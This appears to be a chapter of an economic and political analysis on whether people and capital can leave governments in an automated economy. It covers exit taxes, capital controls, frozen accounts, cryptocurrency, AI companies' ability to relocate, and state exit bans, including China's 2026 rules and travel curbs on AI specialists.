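Capital mobility would matter most under automation, because a government losing its taxes on wages would soon need to tax profits, and owners who saw this coming would have reason to leave first. The government could try to set the tax early and promise to keep it stable, but owners would stay only if they believed that a later government with millions of jobless voters would keep the promise.

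### Indonesia with and without oil money

In *Power in Motion* (1996), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters examined how this power worked in Indonesia under the dictator Suharto. When Suharto took power in the mid-1960s, the economy was in ruins and the government courted foreign investors. When oil prices soared in the 1970s, the government could pay for its plans itself. It placed more restrictions on foreign companies and steered contracts to favored local businesses.

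After oil prices fell in the 1980s, Suharto's government needed private investors again and became more accommodating. In 1985 it transferred most customs inspections from its notoriously corrupt customs service to a Swiss company. This helped small traders as well as multinationals, much as Montesquieu would have predicted. But Suharto continued to jail critics and control elections. Investors had wanted honest ports, but they did not make free elections a condition of investing, and they kept putting money into the country.

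Capital flight eventually helped to bring Suharto down. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, investors pulled out, the currency collapsed, and he resigned amid riots. Indonesia became a democracy, but people who owned little suffered badly in the crisis, as output fell by about 13 percent in 1998 and food prices rose sharply.

Winters's account supports the view that exit restrains a government only if it needs the people who leave, and extends that view to investors. A government that owned AI systems and funded itself from their profits could ignore private capital, as Suharto did during the oil boom.

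### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Governments without such income would face owners who could leave more easily than they can today. Capital is already more mobile than labor, because people care more about where they live than about where their investments are. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen the gap.

Most equipment stays where it is, so investors move capital mainly by putting new equipment somewhere else. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. From then on, she reinvests all her interest in the other. If the interest rate is r, then after n years her capital in the low-tax country is

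2(1 + r)^n − 1

times her capital in the high-tax country. At 5 percent interest, she needs about eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country. At 100 percent, she has three times as much there after a single year. Trammell and Patel give rounder figures of about a decade for the first case and twice as much after one year for the second.

Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up, because she can also buy the replacements elsewhere. Capital used to lose 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent for the graphics processors used in AI. In the table below, interest means what remains after paying for replacements.

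| Interest rate | Value lost each year | Capital in the low-tax country after one year, compared with the high-tax country |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 30% | 2 times |
| 100% | None | 3 times |
| 100% | 30% | 4.7 times |

Fast-aging chips would therefore make capital much more mobile even if interest rates stayed as low as they are now.

Companies today also choose locations partly for their workers, especially skilled ones. Robot factories could go to places with few people or schools, at least until land and energy became scarce. In time, some might operate in international waters or in space. Trammell and Patel conclude that as long as countries compete for capital, the tax rate that brings in the most revenue will be even lower than it is today. Laws against moving assets, and the difficulty of moving power plants, could slow this change.

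Tax havens would also become harder to control. Today a haven's real economy stays small because it has few people, so large countries can easily threaten it. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30 percent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A haven that needed no workers could grow much larger. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and its capital doubles every year, while capital elsewhere grows by 20 percent a year. After nine years it would have more capital than the rest of the world combined, and could threaten any country that tried to punish it.

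A haven would struggle to grow that fast without importing chips and energy, and other governments would have several years to notice. The scenario does suggest that any agreement to tax capital would be easier to enforce before a haven became powerful.

### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive global tax on capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that such a tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. He argues that even if every country taxed capital equally, owners could avoid the tax by saving less.

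Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. With a 20 percent tax, investments have to earn 5 percent before tax, so people stop building machines that would earn less. Workers then have fewer machines, which makes them less productive and lowers their wages. In the long run, savers still get their 4 percent.

Workers can lose more in wages than the tax raises. Suppose each worker uses $1 million of equipment and produces $80,000 a year, which workers and owners split equally, and that output rises with the square root of capital. After the tax, equipment per worker shrinks to $640,000 and output to $64,000. Wages fall by $8,000 per worker, but the government collects only $6,400, so giving workers all the revenue would not make up their loss. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more capital shrinks when the government taxes it.

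This is a serious objection while most people live on wages. It is weaker for someone who has lost her job to a machine, since she has no wages to lose and would gain from the revenue. If labor's share of income fell to zero, that would be true of everyone without capital. Albrecht doubts that the share will fall that far. For capital to outgrow wages without limit, each new machine would have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want, however many machines already existed. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent a year, new chips would have to keep earning 33 percent a year forever.

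Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth, but think that limiting inequality is worth it. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, may raise the money with less harm to growth. They note that it would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy, for the same reason that a stable tax on withdrawn profits does not. Owners could avoid the tax by moving away themselves, but not by moving their factories. Its drawback is that owners who reinvested nearly everything would keep accumulating wealth and the power that comes with it.

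### When would owners' exit help people who own little?

Whether mobile capital protects people who own little depends largely on what the government would do with the revenue it loses. Suppose competition for capital costs a government $30 billion a year but also stops it from seizing property, which would have cost these people $5 billion. If the government is corrupt and would have spent only 5 percent of the lost revenue on them, they lose $1.5 billion in spending and come out ahead. If it would have spent 60 percent on them, they lose $18 billion and would be better off if capital could not leave. *Welfare effects of tax competition* similarly finds that greater capital mobility benefits citizens when impatient politicians are taking a lot for themselves.

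Capital mobility currently does more good than harm because of its effect on wages. Investment usually makes a country's workers more productive, so they gain from it even if their government taxes it lightly. Someone who lived on public payments would gain only from the tax, and competition between governments could drive that tax close to zero. In a fully automated economy, the freedom to move capital could therefore leave people without jobs with no income, even as it protects small savers from rulers who would steal from them.

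Giving the neighbor shares would bring her interests closer to those of other owners, because she would benefit from low taxes on capital and could move her savings if a ruler threatened them. But if she had only a few thousand dollars in shares, she would still lose more from cuts to her public income than she gained from lower taxes, so her holding would have to be substantial.

Owners might also have less reason to object when a government mistreats people who own little. An employer today loses money if the police jail her workers or if they fall ill because a hospital has closed. If machines did the work, she could keep her capital in the country and lose nothing.

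## Can wealth and AI assets leave with their owners?

A person who moves abroad to escape a government needs something to live on when she arrives. Most of a nurse's wealth is her training, which she takes with her. If she earns $60,000 a year and has $20,000 in the bank, losing her savings at the border would cost her four months' pay, and she could start again at a foreign hospital. Someone who gets the same $60,000 a year from $1.5 million in shares would have nothing left if her government kept the shares. A person who lives on a state payment may lose everything even if the government seizes nothing, because the payment can stop when she leaves.

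If AI ended most paid work, nearly everyone would live on shares or state payments. In Clark and colleagues' game, E is what a citizen gains by leaving. A government that can keep her assets or stop her income can make E negative without closing the border.

### Exit taxes

Most countries tax a gain on shares only when the owner sells them. If she moves to a country that doesn't tax such gains and sells there, she may never pay. An exit tax prevents this. It is a tax that a person owes because she leaves a country or gives up its citizenship, usually on gains she has not yet realized. The law treats her as if she had sold everything just before leaving. If her assets are worth V and cost her C, and the law exempts a gain of A, then at tax rate t she owes

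t · (V − C − A)

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American who moves to Portugal owes no exit tax until she renounces her citizenship. Foreigners who give up long-term US residence can owe it too. Under section 877A of the tax code, the IRS, the US tax agency, applies the tax to people in either group who have a net worth of at least $2 million, whose average yearly income tax over the previous five years was above a set amount ($206,000 for 2025), or who fail to certify that they met their tax obligations for those years. The first $910,000 of gain is exempt for 2026, according to Protax Consulting's *IRS releases tax inflation adjustments for tax year 2026*. Someone whose shares cost $1 million and are now worth $5 million would have a taxable gain of $3.09 million, and at a rate of 20 percent she would owe $618,000. She can defer payment.

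Norway has had an exit tax since 2007, but for years it collected almost nothing because the tax lapsed if the owner kept her shares for five years after leaving. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025) reports that between 2012 and 2022 the authorities assessed about 50 billion kroner in exit tax and received about 50 million. Norway abolished the five-year rule in November 2022 and tightened the tax again in 2024. It now charges 37.84 percent on gains above 3 million kroner, and emigrants can pay in twelve yearly installments without interest, or pay everything with interest after twelve years. Norway cancels the tax for anyone who moves back within twelve years and still owns the shares.

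Suppose the founder of a Norwegian company leaves the country with an unrealized gain of 103 million kroner. She owes 37.84 million in exit tax, or about 3.15 million a year for twelve years. She owes this even if she never sells, as Raa and Amdahl explain in *The final Norwegian National Budget for 2025*, and even if the company later fails. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Decision closing a complaint case against Norway on exit taxation* (2025) describes a complaint that collecting the tax even if the company fails violates European rules on free movement. The authority, which enforces those rules in Norway, is pursuing the issue in another case. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down exit taxes that people had to pay at once, but it has held that a country need not reduce the bill if the shares later lose value.

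### Collecting a debt or penalizing departure?

Norway's government argues that its exit tax collects what emigrants already owe. The gains built up while the owner lived in Norway and used its schools, hospitals and roads, and a business owner who stays pays tax when she takes the money out. The government also argues that exit taxes make countries that offer special deals to rich newcomers less attractive, because those countries can exempt only future gains.

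Erick Sam, a legal scholar, goes further in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, arguing that countries should sometimes be free to keep taxing emigrants' worldwide income to recover large losses that their departure unjustly caused. If that failed, he would let a country restrict emigration itself, but only as far as necessary. International law gives regions almost no right to secede, partly because of the harm to those left behind, and he thinks a nearly unlimited right to emigrate is inconsistent with that. He accepts that the right to emigrate should be somewhat broader than the right to secede, and he limits these powers to legitimate governments that respect human rights.

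Opponents reply that an exit tax is a charge for leaving, since it falls due only because the person leaves. Stoll (2012), in *Eduardo Saverin And Echoes of the Reichsfluchtsteuer*, likened a proposed 30 percent US tax to the one Nazi Germany imposed on fleeing Jews. The US proposal was aimed at a Facebook co-founder who had given up his citizenship.

Whether Norway's exit tax penalizes leaving depends on what the owner would have done at home. At 5 percent interest, paying the tax in twelve equal annual installments starting a year from now costs about 74 percent as much as paying it today, which is about the same as paying it all in six years. So if the shares keep their value, the emigrant does no worse than someone who stays and sells within six years, but much worse than someone who stays and holds the shares for decades. The tax is harshest for the founder of a young company whose shares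 may turn out to be worthless.

Even a fair exit tax weakens the threat to leave, because the government loses less when someone goes. Suppose the tax brings in T, measured on the same scale as the other values in the game. Ignoring a protester who then leaves now brings the government 1 + T instead of 1, so it yields only if

L > 1 + T

With L = 1.5 and T = 0.6, the government would ignore a protest it would otherwise have given in to, even if the protester would still be better off abroad.

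Countries that compete for rich newcomers also have reason to hesitate before taxing people who leave. Italy lets wealthy people who move there pay a fixed sum in tax on their foreign income. In its budget for 2027, the government proposed a 26 percent tax on the unrealized gains of people who leave with at least €800,000 in assets (Stenlund 2026, *Förmögna fruktar nytt skatteförslag i Italien*). Critics warned that the tax would make Italy less attractive to rich foreigners. Within days the government was ready to consider changes (Jucan 2026, *Italia face un pas înapoi în privința „taxei de ieșire” pentru bogați*).

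### Germany's flight tax

Germany introduced its flight tax in 1931, before the Nazis came to power, to stop capital from leaving during a financial crisis. Emigrants with more than 200,000 Reichsmarks had to pay 25 percent of their whole wealth, not just of their gains. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching site, the Nazi government lowered the threshold to 50,000 in 1934, so the tax reached the middle class. Revenue rose from 17 million Reichsmarks in 1933 to 342 million in 1938, and about 90 percent of the money came from people fleeing religious or racial persecution.

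Currency controls, also dating from 1931, took even more. An emigrant had to leave what remained after the tax in a blocked account, and the central bank exchanged only part of it for foreign money. If t is the tax rate and q is the share exchanged, she kept

(1 − t) · q

of her wealth. Ritschl (2019), in *Financial Destruction*, estimated the losses year by year.

| Year | Share exchanged (q) | Share of wealth lost |
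|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 80% | 40% |
| 1935 | 35% | 74% |
| 1936 | 19% | 86% |
| 1937 | 10% | 92.5% |

A family with 100,000 Reichsmarks in 1937 paid 25,000 in tax and could exchange 7,500 of the remaining 75,000 for foreign currency. These are averages, and Ritschl thinks officials probably treated Jews worse than others when allocating the currency. Through 1937, the blocked transfers cost emigrants about twice as much as the tax did.

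Ritschl concludes that these losses discouraged Jews from leaving and, together with bureaucratic obstacles, often made emigration impossible. The incentive to stay weakened only in 1938, when the government began to confiscate the wealth of Jews who stayed too. Late that year, officials cut foreign currency allocations to almost nothing, which trapped many people who by then wanted to leave.

Stoll's comparison exaggerates what modern exit taxes do. A 30 percent tax on gains usually takes much less than a 25 percent tax on everything a person owns, and neither the United States nor Norway blocks the rest of the person's money. But the German case exposes a weakness in Sam's proposal to reserve these powers for governments that respect human rights. The flight tax was already law when a government that did not respect them came to power, and that government only had to lower a threshold and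 tighten an exchange quota.

### Capital controls

Capital controls limit the movement of money across borders, whether or not its owner is leaving. Governments usually introduce them in a financial panic. If investors expect a currency to fall, each wants to sell before the others do, and their rush can cause a collapse that might not otherwise have happened. A temporary block can protect people who would have been too slow to move their money.

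Malaysia used this argument in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. It fixed the exchange rate, banned trading of its currency abroad, and required foreign investors who sold Malaysian shares to keep the money in the country for a year. Residents needed permission to invest more than 10,000 ringgit (about $2,600) abroad. In February 1999 the government replaced the one-year rule with a tax on money leaving the country, and abolished the tax in 2001. The economists Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik found that Malaysia recovered faster than countries that had followed the International Monetary Fund's programs. Others replied that markets across the region were already calming when the controls began.

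The controls also protected the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. Capital flight had helped force Suharto from office in neighboring Indonesia that May. Mahathir dismissed his deputy and rival, Anwar Ibrahim, the day after announcing the controls, had him arrested when protests followed, and stayed in power until 2003. Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton found that shares in companies connected to Mahathir rose more than others when the controls began. Malaysia had less foreign debt than Indonesia, so Mahathir might have stayed in power without the controls, but they made capital flight harder.

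Iceland adopted capital controls in 2008, after its three largest banks failed and its currency lost nearly half its value against the euro. Icelanders could still leave the country, but they could change only limited amounts of their savings into foreign money. The government intended the controls to be temporary, but they lasted until March 2017. Iceland's experience shows that people in a democracy can lose financial exit for years and still have a strong voice. Protests brought down the government in January 2009, and voters twice rejected deals to repay foreign governments for a failed bank's debts.

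### Frozen accounts in Canada

Unlike capital controls, which apply to everyone, an asset freeze can target particular people. In early 2022, truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On February 14 the Canadian government used the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. Its orders required banks, without a judge's approval, to freeze protesters' accounts and share their details with the police. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, and the government ended the emergency nine days after declaring it.

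The courts took much longer. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that freezing the accounts was an unreasonable seizure, according to JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024). meadowlakeNOW reported that he criticized the government for not requiring "some objective standard" before banks acted. In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), three Federal Court of Appeal judges agreed that the government had exceeded its powers and violated the constitution. On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the CCLA, one of the groups that had sued. The government argues that the lower courts judged it in hindsight, according to paNOW's *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026).

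The protesters wanted to change policy rather than emigrate, so the freeze weakened voice by making it harder to protest. A government could use the same power to stop someone from leaving with her money. Judges can deter future governments from using it, but the ruling came two years later, too late to help people who needed their savings during the freeze.

### What cryptocurrency changes

A government can freeze a bank account because the bank keeps the record of who owns what and has to obey local law. Bitcoin has no such bank. Owners sign transfers with a secret number called a private key, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies of the ledger and accept any valid signature. Wallet software can convert a key into 12 or 24 ordinary words, which a refugee could memorize and use in another country.

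Canada's orders covered exchanges that held coins for their customers, and these exchanges could comply. But when a court in a related lawsuit ordered the wallet company Nunchuk to freeze protesters' coins, the company replied that it could not, because its users held their own keys.

Governments can intervene at several other points. Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through exchanges that check their identity, so one government can block an emigrant's purchase before she leaves, and another can block her sale after she arrives. Companies that issue coins tied to the dollar can freeze those coins in anyone's wallet. Police can trace payments on Bitcoin's public ledger, and officials can threaten an owner until she gives up her key. In Britain, a court can jail someone who refuses a lawful order to disclose a key.

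Holding the key to cryptocurrency also does not cancel a tax debt. The US exit tax treats all of an emigrant's property as sold, including her cryptocurrency. Norway's exit tax exempts cryptocurrency, according to MojaNorwegia's *Exit tax in Norway*, but a Norwegian who sold shares to buy bitcoin would owe tax on the sale.

Cryptocurrency is most useful to people who prepare early and own things they can sell. A German family with bitcoin in 1937 might have kept most of its savings, but a family with a shop would first have needed a buyer willing to pay a fair price. A whole population is also limited, because selling an asset that can't be moved only changes who owns it. One owner can sell her share of a data center for cryptocurrency and take the proceeds abroad by memorizing the key, but the data center stays where it is, and the buyer's income from it still depends on the local government.

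### Can an AI company leave?

Data centers and their power supply are fixed, while some of the other things an AI company needs can travel.

| Asset | Can it move? | How could a government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power supply | No | It already controls the territory |
| Chips | Yes, by ship or plane | Export controls |
| Model weights | Yes, within hours | Criminal penalties and monitoring |
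| Customer contracts | Yes | Sanctions on banks and customers |

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could send in less than five hours. The weights are worth little without chips to run them on.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block a leading company's departure without asking Congress. Export rules already cover AI chips, even when a company moves its own chips abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners after declaring an extraordinary threat from abroad. Nearly any relocation would involve such a transaction.

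A leading AI company could hardly leave the United States in secret, because it would need millions of chips and smugglers move them in batches of a few thousand. It might abandon its American chips and rebuild elsewhere, but Washington could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chipmaker that supplied it. International banks would also avoid the company to keep doing business in the United States. Redwood Research thinks the company's staff could probably leave with their private money, though whether states can stop AI founders from traveling is a separate question. Redwood also concludes that these companies will no longer be able to resist regulation by threatening to relocate.

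This is convincing about chips, but the legal case for stopping weights from leaving is less certain. The emergency law exempts "informational materials," and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block an order against TikTok. A company might argue that weights qualify, although the exemption excludes some export-controlled information. But as in Canada, a freeze could cripple the company before any court ruled.

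Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* appears to argue the opposite, that AI will give companies much more choice about where to operate. When AI agents do a company's thinking, more of its "labour" can "hop between datacentres." The essay compares this to Delaware, the legal home of many US companies, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. Tesla and SpaceX moved their legal home from there to Texas after a rule change made it easier to leave. The essay accepts that headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to sell in large markets still tie companies to places.

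These claims are compatible because they concern different companies. Suppose an accounting firm in Lyon rents 200 AI agents that run in a French data center. If France raised taxes, the firm could move the work to Ireland the next day. France would lose some business, but the data center could still serve other customers. The company that built the model is much less free to move, because it relies on a huge number of chips and on weights that its government regards as strategic.

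AI could therefore put small countries under more pressure from departing companies while leaving the United States under little. The firm in Lyon can escape French taxes but not a US decision about who may use American models. Redwood Research mentions democratic backsliding as one reason AI companies might want to leave. If the US government did become less democratic, it would be most determined to keep the companies whose departure would hurt it most.

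### Payments that stay behind

For people who own little, the main asset in an automated economy might be a claim on the state. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. To qualify, a person must have lived there for the whole previous year and intend to stay. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, too little to keep many people from leaving. The fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, but residents who move out of state take no share of it with them.

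Alaska's first dividend law was meant to reward people for staying. It would have paid them $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it treated newcomers unequally. A country without a similar legal bar could make its AI dividend rise with length of residence, so that the longer people stayed, the more they would lose by leaving.

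Britain pays its state pension abroad but doesn't always raise it. Pensioners in the EU or the United States get the same yearly increases as those in Britain, but those in Canada, Australia and many other countries get none. Someone who retired to Toronto in April 2016 on the full new pension still gets £155.65 a week, while someone who retired on the same pension and stayed in Britain gets £241.30 in the 2026–27 tax year. The policy affects around 450,000 people, many of whom paid contributions throughout their working lives. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge to it, partly because social security systems exist mainly to meet the needs of residents.

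Governments have a reason to tie payments to residence, since they would otherwise support former residents who no longer pay taxes or spend money in the country. Some still let people take benefits with them, as EU members do for one another's citizens.

People who owned shares instead would find it easier to leave. Suppose one country pays each resident $40,000 a year, and another has given each resident $1 million in shares that earn 4 percent. Someone who leaves the first country loses her whole income, while someone who leaves the second and pays a 30 percent exit tax on the full value keeps $700,000, which earns $28,000 a year. She would be safer still if some of her shares were in foreign companies and held by a foreign bank, because her government could not stop that income as easily as it can freeze a pension.

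## Can states stop people from leaving?

A person whose savings are safe in a foreign bank still has to cross the border. Governments have six main ways to stop her. They can require everyone to get permission to leave, charge people for going, withhold passports, punish relatives, ban named individuals, or use a database to impose bans automatically. The Soviet Union held back almost everyone, at great cost. With newer methods, governments can stop only the people they choose, which is cheaper and much harder to see.

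### Permits and charges

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa for any trip abroad. A Jewish engineer who wanted to move to Israel in the early 1970s had to produce an invitation from a relative there, a reference from her employer and her parents' consent. Asking for the reference revealed that she wanted to leave, and many applicants lost their jobs. Officials could then refuse the visa for years on the grounds that she knew state secrets.

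On August 3, 1972, the Soviet government added an education tax, which required emigrants with degrees to repay the state for their studies. A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 rubles, nearly eight years of the average wage. Few graduates could have saved that much on the wages the state paid them. Norway similarly defends its exit tax as the collection of a debt, but it taxes gains that the emigrant has made.

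Two members of the US Congress, Henry Jackson and Charles Vanik, responded with an amendment to a trade bill. It denied normal tariffs and government credit to countries with state-run economies if they refused to let people emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in March 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, so the threat of losing trade seems to have worked.

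The law itself, which took effect in January 1975, had less effect. Soviet leaders rejected its terms, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. It rose to 51,000 in 1979, when relations with the United States were better, and fell below 1,000 in 1984, after relations had worsened. The amendment was in force during both the rise and the later fall, so it cannot explain them.

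Cuba required its citizens to get an exit permit to leave the country until January 2013. The permit cost about $150, when the average state salary was about $20 a month. After the government abolished it, most Cubans needed only a passport and a country willing to admit them. But the government could still refuse passports to people whose skills it considered vital, and in December 2015 it again made many specialist doctors get permission to leave.

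### Passports and relatives

A government can also withhold the documents people need to travel. In September 2023, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus stopped the country's embassies from issuing or renewing passports. By most estimates, several hundred thousand people had left since the crackdown on the 2020 protests. When their passports expire, they have to go home for new ones, and anyone who took part in the protests risks arrest there.

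The Belarusian rule does little to keep people in the country, but it makes staying abroad harder for those who have left. How much harder depends on where they live. Poland, for example, can issue its own travel documents to Belarusians who cannot safely renew their passports.

Eritrea conscripts men and women into national service that can last for decades, and it rarely grants exit visas to people of service age. The government has also punished the families of people who fled. It has fined parents 50,000 nakfa (about $3,300), which was more than eight years' pay for many conscripts, and jailed some who could not pay. Even so, the United Nations estimated in 2015 that about 5,000 people were leaving every month. The government also profits from those who leave, because emigrants who need help from its embassies have to pay 2 percent of their income.

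### Russia's draft register

In the week after Russia announced a partial mobilization in September 2022, about 98,000 Russians crossed into Kazakhstan. Officials had to hand each man a paper summons and get his signature, so a man could avoid the draft by staying away from home until he reached the border.

An April 2023 law closed this gap by creating an electronic register of summonses. Once officials enter a man's summons, border guards are supposed to stop him from leaving. The summons counts as delivered after seven days, whether or not he has read it. If he still fails to report, he can lose the right to drive, take out a loan or register a home. The government repeatedly delayed the register and started using it in only a few regions in 2025.

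The entry triggers the ban, so no official has to decide that a particular man should stay in Russia. Democracies also restrict travel this way, but more narrowly. In the United States, a parent who owes more than $2,500 in child support generally cannot get a passport.

### The growth of exit bans in China

China once controlled departure much as the Soviet Union did. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) describes how the government treated emigration as a betrayal of socialism until the late 1970s and then gradually relaxed its controls. Chinese travelers no longer need exit visas. The government instead relies on exit bans, official orders that stop a named person from leaving the country.

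Officials can impose these bans for many reasons. China's main immigration law, passed in 2012, covers criminal suspects, people in unsettled civil cases, and anyone a central government department considers a possible threat to national security or interests. Song counts 178 Chinese laws with provisions on exit restrictions. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counts 15, five of them new or amended between 2018 and mid-2023, according to The Business Standard's *China's exit bans multiply as political control tightens under Xi*. Song's total is larger partly because it includes regulations and local rules as well as national statutes.

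Nobody outside the government knows how many people are under a ban. Courts alone barred 34,000 debtors in the three years before March 2019, according to Song. Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under bans at any one time. A total of 50,000 would be about one person in 28,000, and nearly everyone else could board a plane without noticing the system. Safeguard Defenders' estimate leaves out restrictions based on ethnicity, which the group says affect millions. In April 2015, for example, police in Ili, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered all residents with ordinary passports to hand them in and gave no reason.

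Many people learn of a ban only at the airport. Song describes a Shanghai man, Zhao Qinjun, who was refused a new passport because police had put him on an internal list as a fraud suspect. Zhao said nobody had told him he was a suspect. When he appealed, the court upheld the refusal and declined to consider whether he belonged on the list.

### The rules of 2026

On July 31, 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation that took effect on September 15. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lists three grounds on which officials can bar Chinese citizens from leaving.

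| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for crossing the border illegally or getting travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
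| Breaking rules on exports or technology trade in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other central departments | No limit stated |

The authority that imposes a ban has to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban. But it doesn't have to tell the person anything if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation, which are common grounds for a ban.

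The third ground matters most for AI. Officials need only conclude that a violation "may" endanger technological security to bar an engineer from leaving, and the ban could last indefinitely. The consultancy Trivium saw the rules as a sign of how serious China is about keeping key technology at home, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). In response to public worries, China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity and do not affect ordinary travelers.

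Both descriptions may be accurate. *841 号令深度解读* (2026), a law firm's analysis by 宋 and 管, points out that the regulation creates no general requirement to ask permission. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the AFP news agency that such offenses "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He thinks outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when officials apply them.

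### AI specialists and the founders of Manus

The regulation concerns people who have broken a rule, but reported travel limits on AI specialists cover people who haven't. The limits began early in 2026 at the AI company DeepSeek. By May, other companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad.

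In late September, Bloomberg's sources said the limits had spread to families. Spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking now need permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). An executive who gets approval for a conference in Paris has a strong reason to come back if their family has to stay behind. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the government has published no list of the people or jobs affected.

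The case of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, shows that moving abroad may not be enough to escape such controls. According to Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, its founders started the company in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion.

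In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company. By September Manus was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

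Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, out of reach of Chinese border guards until they answered the summons. Holding them gave the government leverage over a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one. It is hard to know how much that leverage mattered, because Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers and so had its own reasons to comply. The ban came before the regulation, but CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese center for trade controls, concludes that the new rules supply a clear legal basis for similar future bans.

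These measures may drive talent away. A young researcher who wants to work abroad someday now has reason to leave before she becomes important enough to need permission. Damien Ma, a China specialist quoted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), argues that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talented people. The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero, quoted by Prior, expects limits on skilled workers to damage China more than limits on money, because a process engineer who cannot board a plane is hard to replace.

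### What automated screening changes

A general permit system is expensive because officials have to review everyone who wants to leave. Travelers crossed China's borders 697 million times in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). If half of those were departures and each needed half an hour of an official's time, the reviews would take nearly 100,000 full-time officials. The country would also lose trade and tourism while travelers waited.

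A computer can check a traveler against a list in a fraction of a second, and adding a name costs almost nothing. The list works better when every traveler has a unique identity. Shandong High People's Court's *关于调整限制出境相关工作的补充通知* (2019) requires courts in that Chinese province to provide an identity number for each Chinese citizen they want stopped, so that border guards do not confuse people with the same name. Chinese law also provides for a single platform through which government departments share border information, according to China Daily's *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*. A tax office, a court and a security agency can then each have someone stopped at any airport.

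Biometric checks make it harder to leave under another name. A forged passport could get a refugee past a guard who looked only at the photograph, but it will not help her if a gate compares her face or fingerprints with a national database. AI could also help a government find people before they reach the border. A system that read bank records and messages could detect that an engineer had sold her apartment and asked a Toronto school about places for her children.

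Face-matching systems make mistakes. If a system wrongly flagged one departing traveler in 100,000, China's airports and land crossings would stop about ten innocent people a day. A government that doesn't have to explain itself to those people can easily tolerate that many errors.

Secret bans also affect people who are not on any list. A journalist who cannot find out whether she is banned may avoid criticizing officials for fear of being added to a list, or put off a trip for fear that she is already on one. Because most travelers pass freely, foreign governments and her neighbors cannot tell from the crowds at the airport that critics are barred from leaving.

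### Whom states keep and whom they let go

Governments tend to hold back the people they need and let the others go. East Germany used the Berlin Wall to keep workers in, but from 1964 it let pensioners visit the West, and it no longer had to pay their pensions if they stayed there. Cuba put prisoners on boats to Florida and later restricted its specialist doctors from leaving. In February 2023 Nicaragua flew 222 political prisoners to Washington and stripped them of their citizenship. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of thousands of people whose taxes it does not need.

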